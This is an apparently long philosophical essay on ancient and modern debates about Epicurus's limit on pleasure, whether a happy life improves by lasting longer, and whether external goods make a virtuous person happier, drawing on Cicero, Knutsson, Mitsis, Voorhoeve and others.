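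He also acknowledges that the view assumes people can reshape their desires as Epicurus asked and that ordinary lives are as full of worry as Epicureans say. These are partly questions of fact, and he says that his claims need more evidence than he provides. The tranquil life also excludes risky ambitions and close ties to people who are likely to suffer. He allows that a more ambitious and open-hearted life may be better, despite the anxiety it brings.

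### The chocolate

Cicero's example compares two men in different conditions, one thirsty and one not, so an Epicurean can dispute the comparison. Tim O'Keefe, in an introductory book on Epicureanism, compares one person at two moments. Someone who is enjoying being "hydrated, full and warm" is offered a small chocolate and greatly enjoys the taste. O'Keefe asks why this would not be more pleasure than before. The chocolate does not relieve hunger, so relief cannot explain the enjoyment, and he keeps the pleasure of being full and warm while he eats it. Knutsson (2022) quotes the example as a concise statement of a common objection, without suggesting that O'Keefe thinks it decisive.

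Epicurus would answer that the chocolate varies the pleasure without increasing it. Cicero had already complained that he did not understand this (II.10). The Latin word *varietas*, he says, applies first to colours and then to poems, speeches, characters and fortunes. He would understand talk of varied pleasure if it meant that different things give people different pleasures. But he cannot see how, as Torquatus claims, a pleasant movement of the senses can vary a pleasure that consists in having no pain.

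Pleasure can vary without increasing if the old pleasure and the new mixture both have an amount and the amounts are equal, just as a singer can change notes without getting louder because both notes have a volume. Epicurus does not explain in the surviving texts how taste and painlessness could be compared in this way. If they cannot be compared, the claim that the chocolate leaves the total unchanged is no better supported than the claim that it raises it.

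The two sides agree more than one might expect. Konstan compares the unneeded extras, such as sweet smells and music, to what Plato called unmixed pleasures, because they do not fill any lack. A woman who has just had lunch may walk past a bakery and be delighted by the smell, although she did not want it beforehand and would not have missed it. Epicurus can accept that such pleasures occur without any prior want, as long as he denies that she then has more pleasure than she had before.

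Knutsson (2019) discusses several scholars who try to explain why the painless state should rank above such pleasures. Jeffrey Purinton holds that painlessness by itself feels neither pleasant nor painful but is the best condition to be in, and that an added bodily pleasure would feel good without making the condition better. He thus accepts Cicero's three states as a description of how people feel and keeps the limit as a claim about what is good. But Purinton also says that someone who can have painlessness with or without such a pleasure has a reason to choose it with the pleasure. Painlessness alone would then not be the complete good by the test of addition that Plato applied to pleasure in the *Philebus*.

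John Cooper proposes instead that there is only one feeling of pleasure, and that the painless state gives it in its purest form. More exciting pleasures, he says, are often mixed with the stress of a strong desire. As Knutsson objects, this explains why a calm evening may be better than a frantic one, but not why it is better than an evening of music or conversation, which Cooper agrees is usually free of such stress.

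Julia Annas suggests that Epicurus would reply that people expect a positive thrill from life because they have false beliefs about what they need, and that they would find freedom from trouble satisfying if they corrected those beliefs. Knutsson finds this unconvincing, since plenty of people have presumably thought critically about the matter and still disagree with Epicurus. He proposes instead that unmixed pleasures such as gardening, reading and good conversation are themselves cases of tranquillity, because they free people from worry, boredom and dissatisfaction. This suggests a way to deal with the chocolate too, which he develops in his later work.

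### A ceiling on how experiences feel

In a later work, the draft *Undisturbedness as the hedonic ceiling* (first published in 2022, last updated in June 2023), Knutsson defends the claim that no experience is at a higher hedonic level than an undisturbed one, meaning that none feels better to the person having it. He does not offer this as an interpretation of Epicurus. The claim is not about what people want or which experiences are better, so one could accept it and still think that grief at a friend's funeral is more worth having than an undisturbed hour in the bath. Knutsson also leaves open whether undisturbed experiences are pleasant.

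The answer depends largely on what counts as undisturbed. Knutsson begins with 52 unpleasant feelings that Andrew Moore lists in an encyclopedia article on hedonism, from ache and agitation to vexation. He adds about three dozen more, including envy, impatience, longing, tiredness and worry, and then others such as feeling unloved, overworked, stuck or like an impostor. An undisturbed experience contains no unpleasant form of any of them. Freedom from discontent is especially demanding, because it rules out any feeling that something, even something far away, ought to be better.

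If a critic finds an unpleasant feeling missing from Knutsson's list, Knutsson will add it. This is reasonable as long as he adds only feelings that are unpleasant in themselves. If he also added the mere lack of an enjoyment, such as not tasting chocolate, his claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how people feel.

Knutsson gives five reasons for taking the claim seriously. Differences in how good people feel seem to match differences in how disturbed they are, as when someone feels better because he is less bored. When Knutsson examines his own experiences, he finds nothing that would put them above an undisturbed one. People's behaviour seems explicable without such higher experiences, since their choices may aim to reduce boredom, frustration and unpleasant wants. He can understand how an experience could be flawed, as in illness, but not what it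 would mean for one to be better than undisturbed. Finally, a theory with only disturbances and their absence is simpler than one with pleasure, pain and a neutral state between them.

The first two reasons rest partly on his own introspection and memory, as he says. His explanation of behaviour is possible, but so is the usual one, that people eat chocolate because it tastes good. His difficulty in understanding positive experiences will not persuade people who think they have had them. The appeal to simplicity works better against Cicero than against O'Keefe, because someone who thinks that the chocolate adds pleasure needs only a scale that continues upward, not a neutral state.

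### Whether anyone is ever undisturbed

A counterexample to Knutsson's claim has to include an undisturbed experience and another that feels better. He mostly disputes that the first experience is undisturbed. A person can be hydrated, full and warm and still be bored or lonely. He doubts that people are usually undisturbed during a conversation like the one between Cicero and Torquatus. When Knutsson stands still and attends to his own experience, he notices slight discomfort from his soles pressing on the floor, along with some boredom, resistance or discontent. He cannot remember ever having an undisturbed experience.

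Knutsson asked others with a background in philosophy. Some thought they could always find a disturbance, such as tension or a sense of needing to get back to work, but one said he sometimes found none, for instance while meditating. Knutsson suspects that people like him overlook something, perhaps because they have got used to a constant feeling or are too unpractised at introspection to recognise it. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who suggests that anxiety may keep people alert to threats without being noticed.

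On this account, the chocolate probably makes O'Keefe's person feel better, but only because it relieves boredom or dissatisfaction he had not noticed. If he had really been undisturbed, the taste would not have increased his pleasure.

This defends the limit on pleasure by setting it much higher than Epicurus did. For Epicurus, bread and water could be enough to reach the limit, and much of the appeal of his doctrine is that ordinary people can reach it. If Knutsson is right, it may be that nobody ever has. Almost everyone could then feel better than they do, often through small luxuries. Even pleasures engineered to exceed the human range could at most bring someone up to the limit, but that might be a large improvement.

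Knutsson also disputes the second part of the counterexample, that some experience feels better than an undisturbed one. A possible example is taking 5-MeO-DMT, a drug said to give some of the most pleasant experiences known. Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher who has tried it, says in a conversation that Knutsson (2023) published that it felt no better than the closest he has come to being undisturbed. This is one person's testimony, and Thisdell had read Knutsson's draft before they spoke and already held a similar view. Knutsson acknowledges that such reports may be unreliable and may not hold for everyone.

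Thisdell would number hedonic levels from zero downwards, with complete undisturbedness at zero. He and Shawn Prest have written that the best possible state is full neutrality, which they equate with having no experience. On that view, the Cyrenaics were right to compare the highest state to a dead man's, but wrong to treat this as an objection. Knutsson does not make this view part of his claim, though he does believe that experiences are never positive. He notes that, on Joshua Fox's reading, Schopenhauer thought much the same. In this account, pleasure is only relief at the removal of pain, and people mistake the neutral state for something good because it feels so much better than pain.

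So Knutsson's arguments, even if they succeed, support only half of Epicurus's view. They would show that nothing feels better than being undisturbed, but not that being undisturbed is a great pleasure. This difference matters in practice. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that prioritises preventing suffering, uses the ceiling to question whether happiness can make up for suffering at all, whereas Epicurus used his limit to show that a blessed life is within reach.

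### What introspection can settle

One objection, which Knutsson received in correspondence, starts from two disturbed experiences rather than a perfectly undisturbed person. Both contain exactly the same disturbance, but one also includes the taste of a pleasant dessert, and presumably feels better. If all the disturbance is then removed from both, the one with the dessert should still feel better. Knutsson replies that the dessert may not have made a difference even at the start. Desserts normally reduce boredom, sadness or want, and if we stipulate that this one does not, he thinks our ordinary expectations no longer apply.

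His reply is consistent but hard to accept. Suppose a man with a sore knee eats a slice of cake, and his knee hurts as much as before. Most people would say he is enjoying himself more than he was. Knutsson has to say that the cake eased some other disturbance, or that the man is wrong about how he feels.

Two other correspondents suggested an argument based on the distances between levels of feeling. Suppose that a woman at her calmest, when she can find nothing wrong, is at level 50, and that removing the small disturbances she has missed would take her to 55. If dancing with her friends takes her to 80, then complete undisturbedness is not the greatest pleasure. Knutsson answers that it is disputable whether feelings can be measured so precisely, and that complete undisturbedness might feel far better than she imagines. He also thinks the disturbances she has missed may be large ones,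 such as hopelessness or insecurity, that affect her whole experience.

The last reply creates a problem for Knutsson's own case. If people can fail to notice hopelessness even when looking for it, introspection is a poor guide to how they feel, including when Knutsson reports that he finds nothing positive in his experiences. He is aware of the general difficulty and cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that people's theories and expectations distort reports of experience to an extreme degree. Someone convinced that pleasure is only relief may be as liable to this as anyone else.

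To show that reports of a disturbance are usually trustworthy, Knutsson cites Christopher Hill's view that affirming an experience should count for much more than denying one. This helps him against someone who denies feeling any disturbance. But it helps O'Keefe's chocolate eater at least as much. The chocolate eater affirms a positive feeling and Knutsson denies that there is one, so Hill's view favors the chocolate eater's report.

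Introspection therefore cannot refute the limit, because a defender can always suggest that the calm person was not quite calm. But it gives some evidence against the limit, since many people who pay attention to a good taste or a piece of music report something more than relief. Without an independent reason to distrust all these reports, it is more plausible that painlessness is a pleasant and perhaps very valuable state to which people can add further enjoyment. Epicurus would still be right that they don't need that enjoyment.

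A better test would compare how much many people, rather than one, gain from the same treat. If pleasures only remove disturbances, an unexpected chocolate should do the most for people who are bored, anxious or dissatisfied, less for calmer people, and almost nothing for the calmest. If the calmest people gain about as much as everyone else, that would count against the limit. The test would still rely on what people report, but it wouldn't require anyone to be perfectly undisturbed. The treat would also need to be one that nobody had been looking forward to, because someone who has been waiting for a chocolate has a want for it to remove.

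Knutsson could reply that even the calmest people have large disturbances that nobody can detect. But then no result could count against his claim, and he would lose his first reason for believing it, which was that people seem to feel better the less disturbed they are.

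## Does a happy life become better by lasting longer?

The dispute about the chocolate concerned how good a person can feel at one moment. Someone who could not feel any better might still feel that way for longer, and most people would call that an improvement. Bentham would too, since he measured pleasure by its intensity and duration. *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* (Voorhoeve 2018) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman turned Bentham's measure into a procedure. People rate how strongly they feel various emotions during intervals of a fixed length, on a scale from 0 to 6. Kahneman then adds up the ratings for good feelings, weighted by time, and subtracts the total for bad ones.

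Suppose that every day of a person's life is at level 1. The sum is 1 for a single day and 18,250 for fifty years of 365 days. By this measure, the fifty years rank above eight years at 6, the top of the scale, which total 17,520.

Epicurus and the Stoics measured happiness by how good a person's condition is, and by that measure one happy day equals fifty happy years. Similarly, a bath kept at forty degrees for an hour is no hotter than one kept there for a minute. But a happy person may still think it matters how long the happiness lasts.

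### Four ancient answers

In *Principal Doctrines* 19 to 21, Epicurus says that unlimited time and limited time contain equal pleasure, "if one measures pleasure's extent by reason". On his account, the flesh takes pleasure to be limitless and would need limitless time to get it all. The mind understands where the limit lies and rids itself of fears about the future, and so secures a complete life without needing unlimited time. It does not avoid pleasure, but when death comes, it does not leave as if it had missed some part of the best life. Voorhoeve adds a practical reason for this view. A person who counted every further day as a gain would long for more days and worry about losing them, and so would not be tranquil.

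In Cicero's *De Finibus* (III.45–46), Cato explains the Stoic comparison of happiness to timeliness. A remark that comes at the right moment does not become more timely by going on, and Cato thinks that right conduct and happiness likewise do not become better by lasting longer. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, he adds, many shoes are no better than few, and big shoes are no better than small ones. Opponents objected that health is worth more when it lasts, so wisdom should be too. Cato answers that duration is the right measure for health but not for virtue, and that by their reasoning a long childbirth would be better than a short one.

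A Stoic can hold that more life is worth selecting even though it adds nothing to happiness. Similarly, any traveller would rather have a shoe that lasts the whole journey than one that falls apart at the first milestone, even if both fit equally well. In his ninety-third letter, Seneca counts age among external things. Lucilius had complained that the philosopher Metronax died too soon, and Seneca replies that a life can be complete though short, as a man can be complete though small.

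Aristotle accepted part of the view that a happy life does not become better by lasting longer. In I.6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he denies that a good is any better for being eternal, since a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. In X.4 he says that pleasure, like seeing, is whole at every moment. An act of seeing needs nothing later to complete it, whereas building a temple is incomplete until the temple is finished.

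But Aristotle thought that happiness takes time. His definition in I.7 ends with "in a complete life", and in X.7 he says that contemplation will be complete human happiness if it has a complete length of life, because nothing that belongs to happiness is incomplete. This is consistent with what he says about pleasure, since an hour of contemplation can be whole as contemplation even if the life it belongs to has hardly begun. He does not say how many years are enough, but he does say that children cannot be happy, because they are too young for fine actions, and that a disaster like Priam's can come late in life.

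Aristotle leaves open whether more time helps once a life is long enough. At III.9 he says death will pain a brave man more the happier he is, since he knows he is losing the greatest goods, which suggests that further years would have been worth having. But at IX.8 he says a good man would choose a single year of fine living over many years of ordinary life. If happiness were summed over time, as Kahneman proposes, one year could beat fifty only if its days were worth, on average, more than fifty ordinary days each, but Aristotle gives no sign of having such a calculation in mind.

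Plotinus, a Platonist of the third century CE, devoted a whole treatise, *Ennead* I.5, to whether happiness increases with time. He concluded that it does not, because happiness is a present state and past years of happiness no longer exist. In chapter 6, as translated by MacKenna in *Tratado 36,6 (I, 5,6)*, he says that nobody can get a larger amount by adding what has passed away to what is present. He then considers whether a long misery is worse than a short one, and replies that a lingering illness gets worse only because the body deteriorates. If the patient's condition never changed, earlier days of illness would add nothing to the present day's trouble. Plotinus does allow that happiness increases with virtue, though not with duration.

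This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that past happiness accumulates inside a happy person, but it does not help with choices about the future. A woman choosing between a day and a year of steady toothache has no past pain to add in either case, yet she would be foolish not to care which she got. Plotinus's deeper reason for his view is that true happiness belongs to a life outside time, where nothing comes earlier or later. Readers who do not accept his metaphysics still have to explain why the length of a toothache matters if the length of a happy life does not.

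### A minute of wisdom

Cicero thought that the Stoics were entitled to ignore how long happiness lasts and that Epicurus was not. He says at II.87–88 that someone who places the good entirely in virtue can consistently hold that happiness is complete as soon as virtue is. Plutarch thought that even the Stoics failed to keep to this. In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, his tract on their self-contradictions, he compares two claims by Chrysippus. In many places Chrysippus says that people who have been happy for a long time are no happier than those who have been happy for a moment. But in the sixth book of his *Moral Questions* he says that one ought not even to stretch out a finger for wisdom that would last only an instant, or only for the last minute of life.

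Plutarch points out that this would be merely strange if wisdom were a means to happiness, as he says Epicurus thought. But for the Stoics wisdom is happiness itself, so Chrysippus seems to hold both that a moment's happiness is as desirable as an eternity of it and that it is worth nothing.

A Stoic could reply that a flash of wisdom is not really wisdom. Cato says in *De Finibus* (III.50) that virtue involves steadfastness and consistency throughout life. Chrysippus, as quoted by Stobaeus, says that a person who has made the greatest possible progress performs every appropriate action, but is not happy until these actions acquire a certain firmness. Insight that comes and goes lacks this firmness, just as telling the truth once does not make someone honest. The doctrine that length makes no difference would then apply only to people whose wisdom is settled.

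This reply doesn't cover wisdom gained in the last minute of life. Suppose a woman reaches settled wisdom and is killed by a falling roof tile a minute later. Her wisdom was as firm as anyone's, and by Stoic standards she died perfectly happy, yet Chrysippus seems to say that becoming wise was not worth the smallest effort. Plutarch reports that the remark came just after an observation that not every good brings equal joy and not every good deed gives equal grounds for pride. Chrysippus may therefore have meant only that a minute of wisdom is nothing to boast about, which would remove the contradiction. But the words Plutarch quotes are about what a person ought to do, and they read more naturally as a concession to the ordinary view that wisdom is worth more to someone who has time to live by it.

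### Whether a hedonist can ignore time

Against Epicurus, Cicero argues that if duration does not increase pleasure, it does not increase pain either. Since everyone agrees that a long pain is worse than a short one, a long pleasure should be better than a short one. Rosenbaum (1990), in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life*, answers that Cicero is thinking of agreeable sensations, which belong to kinetic pleasure. He says the pleasure that has a limit is more like complete health, which a person either has or lacks. Ten years of it do not make anyone healthier than a week does. Rosenbaum grants that a longer life may contain a higher proportion of pleasant days, for instance when it began badly. But he takes Epicurus to be talking about how much time a person needs to have the highest good, and any length of time is enough for that.

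He also denies that pain and pleasure must behave alike. A thirsty man gets thirstier until he drinks, but once he has drunk enough, his thirst is gone and more time cannot reduce it further.

Thirst suits this argument because it becomes more intense, which was also how Plotinus explained illness. Cicero could instead ask about a headache that stays the same for a month. Epicurus evidently thought that the length of a pain mattered, since in *Principal Doctrines* 4 he reassures the sick that intense pain is very brief, which would be no comfort if a year of it were no worse than an hour.

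An Epicurean might use a comparison with debt to explain why pain gets worse by lasting longer but the highest pleasure does not get better. A debt grows with interest the longer it runs, but a man who owes nothing this year cannot owe less next year. If painlessness means only that nothing is wrong, then only the length of the bad periods matters. But this gives the highest pleasure a value of zero, whereas Epicurus considered it the highest good. It is hard to see why a second day of that good adds nothing when a second day of pain adds something. The comparison suits Hieronymus better, since he denied that painlessness is a pleasure.

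The classicist David Furley objected that Epicurus confused greater pleasure with more pleasure. Sight may be complete at every moment, but nobody is content with seeing just one thing. Similarly, it may be irrational to want health that is better than complete, but it is not irrational to want to be healthy for longer. Rosenbaum replies that Furley has shown only that wanting more time is not irrational. A wish can be neither rational nor irrational, so a person may want more time without having a reason to. Most people would choose fifty pleasant years over twenty-five, but Rosenbaum thinks this shows only that they prefer the longer life.

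Rosenbaum notices a difficulty with this reply. Epicurus's evidence for hedonism was what infants want. If their wanting pleasure is evidence of its value, the nearly universal wish for a longer life should be evidence of that life's value too, unless the wish is unnatural. Rosenbaum suggests that it is unnatural because it rests on the false belief that happiness requires a long life. But someone can want more years because she expects to enjoy them, without believing that happiness requires them.

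Long and Sedley, who edited a standard collection of Hellenistic texts, take Epicurus to be making the weaker claim that people can reach the same level of pleasure in a finite time as in an infinite one, and that repetition will not take them higher. Epicurus could then agree that a long happy life is better than a short one. Mitsis, in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, thinks this concedes too much. If death deprives a happy person of something worth having, it harms her. The warning that worry will spoil the present gives her a reason not to think about death, but it doesn't show that death is harmless. The text supports Mitsis, because Epicurus says that the dying mind has not fallen short of the best life, and it would have fallen short if a longer life had been better.

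### The time before birth

Mitsis finds an argument for Epicurus's claim in Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BCE who put Epicurean philosophy into verse. Lucretius argues that the time after people die should not trouble them because it mirrors the endless time before they were born, which does not trouble them. Mitsis infers that people do not value the length of their lives for its own sake, since they would otherwise wish for an earlier birth as much as for a later death.

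Thomas Nagel objected that the time before birth differs from the time after death. A man who dies at eighty could have died at ninety, but nobody could have been born much earlier than he was, because a child born then would have been someone else. Mitsis replies with the case of a man who believes he is thirty and then learns that his adoption agency recorded the wrong birth date and he is really twenty-nine. He is the same person, but he has lost a year of past life. Few people would regret this as much as learning that they would die a year early. Mitsis adds that the date of someone's birth can affect his plans just as the date of his death can. If the man had been hurrying to finish an opera before he turned thirty, he would be delighted by the news.

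Derek Parfit accepted that people care more about the future than the past, and argued that this is rational even if it is bad for them. He imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember the last few hours. Either he had a very painful ten-hour operation yesterday and a drug made him forget it, or he will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Parfit would be relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation.

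Mitsis thinks this preference applies only to things people feel. Suppose a woman has a secret admirer at some point in her life and never finds out. It makes no difference to her whether this happens at school or in a nursing home, and if being admired is a small good, she would choose ten such episodes in the past over one in the future. Nobody feels death either, so Mitsis concludes people should look at the time after death as calmly as the time before birth.

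Nobody feels being dead, but unlike the secret admirer, an early death prevents dinners and conversations that the person would have felt. Parfit's patient cares most about such future experiences. Mitsis objects that people value some experiences equally whether they are past or future. For example, a man need not value learning a language less once he has done it. This seems much less true of dinners, though Mitsis may be right about languages.

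Mitsis also sees that the comparison might backfire, since someone convinced that the two periods are alike might start to regret not being born sooner. He suggests that Epicurus would tell her to care only about what is in her power, which excludes the time before her birth and, ultimately, her death. But people have some control over when they die, as Mitsis acknowledges. They can give up smoking, for example.

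### When an Epicurean can die too soon

Gisela Striker, replying to Mitsis, argues that the Epicureans tried to cure the wrong fear, because people mostly fear dying before their lives are complete rather than being dead. She compares the stages people expect to pass through in life to the acts of an opera. Telling someone that the length of her life does not matter is like telling an opera lover that she may as well leave after the first act. Striker's view would explain why some old people, like Socrates, face death calmly. Mitsis answers that Lucretius did consider early death, since one of his examples is a man in the prime of life, taken from his home and small children.

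Rosenbaum asks what would make a life complete in Striker's sense. Any career could have been more successful, and a woman who has seen her grandchildren may want to see her great-grandchildren. If completeness depends on a person's own goals, people could avoid dying too soon by never adopting goals that death might defeat. He thinks Epicurus was talking about complete living, which has no required length. A person lives completely when she is fully engaged in what she is doing, without pain, fear or desires that interrupt her. A novelist who works this way and dies halfway through the book has not missed anything essential to her happiness. It also follows that if a boy lived like this and died at fifteen, his life would not be incomplete.

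Striker's idea is vague, as Rosenbaum says, but that isn't a serious fault. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, yet there are plainly children and adults. Aristotle's "complete life" is equally vague, but it still rules out a life of ten years.

Mitsis takes a less extreme view of early death than Rosenbaum does. He thinks that dying young is not a misfortune for someone who is already completely happy. But he allows that people who are not yet happy may have reason to fear death, because even the limited abilities that Epicurus thought necessary may take time to develop.

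James Warren gives this exception a larger role in his book *Facing Death* (2004). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Warren thinks that peace of mind completes an Epicurean life, that people can reach it fairly early in adulthood, and that anyone who dies before reaching it dies prematurely. He has ancient support from Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BCE. Early death was a major topic of Philodemus's treatise *On Death*, according to a review in the same journal. In a passage that Voorhoeve quotes from Warren's book, Philodemus says it is reasonable to try to live long enough to attain the best life, and that some young people die miserably because they have not. A person who has attained it, he says, goes about "already ready for burial" and enjoys a single day as if it were eternity.

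Warren's reading fits the wording of *Principal Doctrines* 20, where the mind has to secure the complete life before it can do without more time. But it creates a problem for beginners. A young Epicurean is right to think that she will miss the goal if she dies this year, but that thought may disturb her, and the disturbance keeps her from reaching the goal. The reviewer says that telling her to give up the fear looks like special pleading. The danger of early death was also real. Voorhoeve cites estimates that fewer than half of people in antiquity lived to twenty, and that a twenty-year-old had an 8 per cent chance of dying within five years and could expect to live another 28 years.

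Warren finds a second problem. If Epicureans who have reached the goal already have complete lives, they seem to have no positive reason to go on living, "beyond a mere inertia".

On Voorhoeve's account, the sage wants to spend tomorrow at peace with her friends if she is alive, but she doesn't want to stay alive in order to do so. Similarly, a guest may want a seat by the fire if he stays for dinner, without wanting to stay for the sake of the seat. The sage can also have desires that her death will not frustrate. Epicurus, for instance, wanted his school to survive him and provided for it in his will. Voorhoeve assumes that something can be bad for a reasonable and well-informed adult only if it frustrates one of her desires. The sage's death frustrates none of hers, so it is not bad for her, and more time would not make her life better.

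This allows Voorhoeve to accept part of an objection by Bernard Williams, who compared the life of someone who dies very young, before enjoying any of its rewards, with that of someone who has them into old age. Williams could not see how a hedonist could deny that the longer life is better. Voorhoeve can agree, since he thinks death is bad for people who would otherwise have become tranquil. He denies only that a second decade of tranquillity makes a sage's life better.

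On this account, though, extra time is worthless to the sage because of what she wants, not because of the nature of pleasure. Another woman might have equally pleasant days and hope for many more. She would lose something by dying, even if her pleasure had reached the same limit. Epicurus would say that such a hope must eventually make her anxious, but that is a psychological claim, and some people seem to look forward to old age without worrying much about whether they will reach it.

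It is also odd that people could stop something from being good for them by training themselves not to want it. A prisoner who has reasoned himself out of wanting freedom may be calmer than the others, but most people would still think that releasing him would do him good. Voorhoeve admits a further drawback of the sage's security. The sage can have no projects that require her to stay alive, except becoming tranquil, and nobody she loves can depend heavily on her for their happiness.

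## Do external goods make a happy person happier?

The Epicurean sage protects her happiness by not wanting anything that death could take from her. Most people want things they can lose, such as health, children and a good reputation, and think their lives go better with them. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (V.82), his friend Marcus Piso compares the lives of Quintus Metellus and Regulus. Metellus held the highest offices in Rome and celebrated a triumph. Three of his four sons became consuls and the other a praetor, all four outlived him, and his three daughters married. Regulus died a prisoner of the Carthaginians, from hunger and lack of sleep. Piso asks whether Metellus was happier, supposing both men were wise.

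The Stoics hold that external goods cannot make a happy person happier, because only virtue contributes to happiness. Two virtuous people must therefore be equally happy. In Cicero's *On Ends*, Piso disagrees, defending the view of Antiochus of Ascalon that every wise person is happy but that one can be happier than another.

### Happy and happiest

Antiochus taught Cicero in Athens in 79 BCE, and none of his books survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antiochus of Ascalon* (2005) explains that he agreed with Aristotle's school about which things are good, but argued for this view from Stoic starting points. He began, as the Stoics did, with the newborn's attachment to itself, but reached a different conclusion. He thought that someone who develops well comes to see reason as the most important part of himself, which makes virtue, the perfection of reason, his greatest good.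 But he also has a body, so health is still good for him.

Cicero makes the same point against the Stoics by comparing human beings with corn (*De Finibus* IV.37). Nature discards the green blade once the ear has formed, but it does not discard the senses when a human being acquires reason, so it is odd for the Stoics to leave the body out of the human good.

Antiochus therefore distinguished two grades of happiness. Virtue alone is enough for a happy life (*vita beata* in Cicero's Latin), but the happiest life (*vita beatissima*) needs other goods as well. Piso says that bodily goods are as hard to see beside the virtues as stars in sunlight, so a wise person can be happy without them (V.71). He adds that it would go too far to say they have no importance.

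Piso is less clear about goods outside the body. He says that friends, children and one's country are worth wanting for their own sake but form no part of the ultimate good, because otherwise nobody could ever attain it (V.68). They matter because looking after them is a way of acting well. This fits poorly with his own example, since most of what he says in Metellus's favour concerns Metellus's children and offices, which are external goods. Piso could say that Regulus was less happy because of his bodily suffering, but then Metellus would have been just as happy without any of his sons' consulships.

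### Fortune and the scales

Antiochus claimed Aristotle's authority for this doctrine, but the Peripatetics disagreed about how much fortune matters. Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil and successor, gave it a large role in his book *On Happiness*. Piso objects that if Theophrastus was right, wisdom alone could not guarantee happiness, and he thinks the theory is too weak to do justice to virtue (V.12).

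According to Cicero (*Tusculan Disputations* V.24–25), Theophrastus held that torture, exile, the loss of children and the ruin of one's country do a great deal to make a life miserable. He came close to saying outright that a man on the wheel, a Greek instrument of torture, cannot be completely happy. Other philosophers attacked him for praising the verse "Fortune, not wisdom, rules the life of man". Cicero agrees that the sentiment is feeble but calls it consistent, because if many goods depend on the body and on chance, then chance has more power over a life than good judgement does.

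Critolaus, a Peripatetic of the second century BCE, gave virtue much more weight. He imagined a pair of scales with the goods of the mind in one pan and all bodily and external goods in the other. In C. D. Yonge's translation of the *Tusculan Disputations* (V.51), it would take the whole earth and sea to balance the goods of the mind. Piso borrows the image, and in H. Rackham's translation of his speech, the pan with virtue in it outweighs earth and sea (V.91). The difference in wording matters because, if earth and sea would balance virtue, its weight is very large but finite.

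Cicero asks why Critolaus, having weighted the scales so heavily toward virtue, didn't say that virtue alone makes the happiest life. A possible answer is that Critolaus, according to Sharples in *The Sufficiency of Virtue for Happiness*, defined happiness as a "fullness" made up of goods of the soul, the body and the outside world. The scales show how much each kind of good matters, but fullness requires all of them, just as a jigsaw puzzle missing one small piece is nearly finished but still incomplete.

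### Cicero's dilemma

Cicero argues in Book V that Piso's position faces a problem whether or not pain and poverty are evils, which Cicero does not claim to know (V.77–86). If they are evils, a wise man may suffer many of them at once. Cicero imagines someone who is blind, infirm, gravely ill, exiled, childless, destitute and on the rack, and he cannot see how anyone who counts all these as evils can call the man happy. If they are not evils, the Stoics are right that they take nothing away from happiness, and the Peripatetic doctrine that there are three kinds of goods fails.

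The Stoic Zeno would say that the man on the rack is happy, and even supremely happy, because happiness, like virtue, has no degrees. Cicero doubts that a jury of ordinary people would believe either Zeno or Piso, but he thinks a learned jury would find the Stoics consistent and their opponents inconsistent. He compares the Stoic system to geometry, where anyone who grants the premises must grant everything else.

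Antiochus could reply that the man on the rack is happy but not supremely happy. Cicero attacks this distinction in *De Finibus*. He argues that anything added to enough is too much, but nobody has too much happiness, so "no one is happier than a happy man" (Yonge's translation). In the *Tusculan Disputations* (V.23), he argues that a man who still lacks something that would make him happier is not yet happy.

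These arguments are weaker than they look. A student can pass an examination without full marks. She has all the marks she needs to pass, but a higher score would not give her too many. Antiochus can say that happiness is like passing. Cicero's argument works only if being happy means having every good and no evil, and he defines it in roughly this way a little later in the *Tusculan Disputations* (V.28). Antiochus is plainly wrong by that definition, but he had no reason to accept it.

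The dispute is partly about how the word "happy" works. Cicero treats it like "innocent", since a man who commits only small offences is still not innocent (V.41). Piso treats it more like "profitable", since a business that makes enormous profits and one small loss is still profitable, and a field with a single stalk of wild oats still has a good crop (V.91). He adds that people kept calling Marcus Crassus "the unsmiling" although he was known to have laughed once. In ordinary speech, "happy" does seem closer to "profitable".

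But a field with enough wild oats no longer has a good crop, and enough misfortune could likewise outweigh virtue. This is a serious problem for Antiochus, who says that a wise person is always happy, whatever happens. If virtue adds 1,000 to the value of a life and each serious misfortune subtracts 50, twenty misfortunes would cancel a wise person's virtue and one more would make the value of that life negative. Antiochus might reply that no life contains that much misfortune, but then the wise person's happiness would depend partly on people not living long enough to suffer more.

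The alternative is to say that no amount of other goods or evils can match virtue. Virtue would then work like the first letter in a dictionary's ordering of words, where later letters matter only between words that begin alike. If so, every wise person has a better life than any unwise person, and other goods still give Metellus a better life than Regulus, who is equally virtuous. Piso says something close to this when he claims that the smallest amount of mental excellence surpasses all the goods of the body (V.93). The view is consistent, but it makes his comparison with the field useless, because whether a crop is good depends on how much of it is weeds.

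It also commits him to saying that a man can suffer every evil except vice and still be happy, which few people would accept. Piso's best illustration is Arcesilaus, a head of Plato's Academy, who told a visitor during an attack of gout that no pain had travelled from his feet to his chest. Piso adds that Arcesilaus would still have preferred to have no pain. This is believable of a brave man with gout, but harder to believe of someone who has lost his children, because grief affects the mind directly.

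### The charge of renaming

In Book IV, where Cicero argues against Cato, he makes nearly the opposite complaint. He says that the Stoics agree with the Peripatetics about health, wealth and freedom from pain, and have only changed the words. The Stoics call these things "preferred" and worth selecting, while the Peripatetics call them good and worth desiring, but as far as Cicero can see the Stoics value them no less. Piso repeats the charge in Book V, comparing the Stoics to thieves who alter the marks on stolen goods (V.74).

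Some of Cicero's evidence comes from how Stoics talk outside the classroom. He argues that no advocate could tell a court that exile and the confiscation of his client's property are merely "to be rejected" and not evils. The Stoic Panaetius wrote a letter on enduring pain but never argued in it that pain is not an evil, which should have been his strongest point. Cicero also doubts that the Stoics' new terms help anyone. People who ask why pain is not an evil are told that it is hateful, unnatural and hard to bear, but not wicked, and this does not help them bear it.

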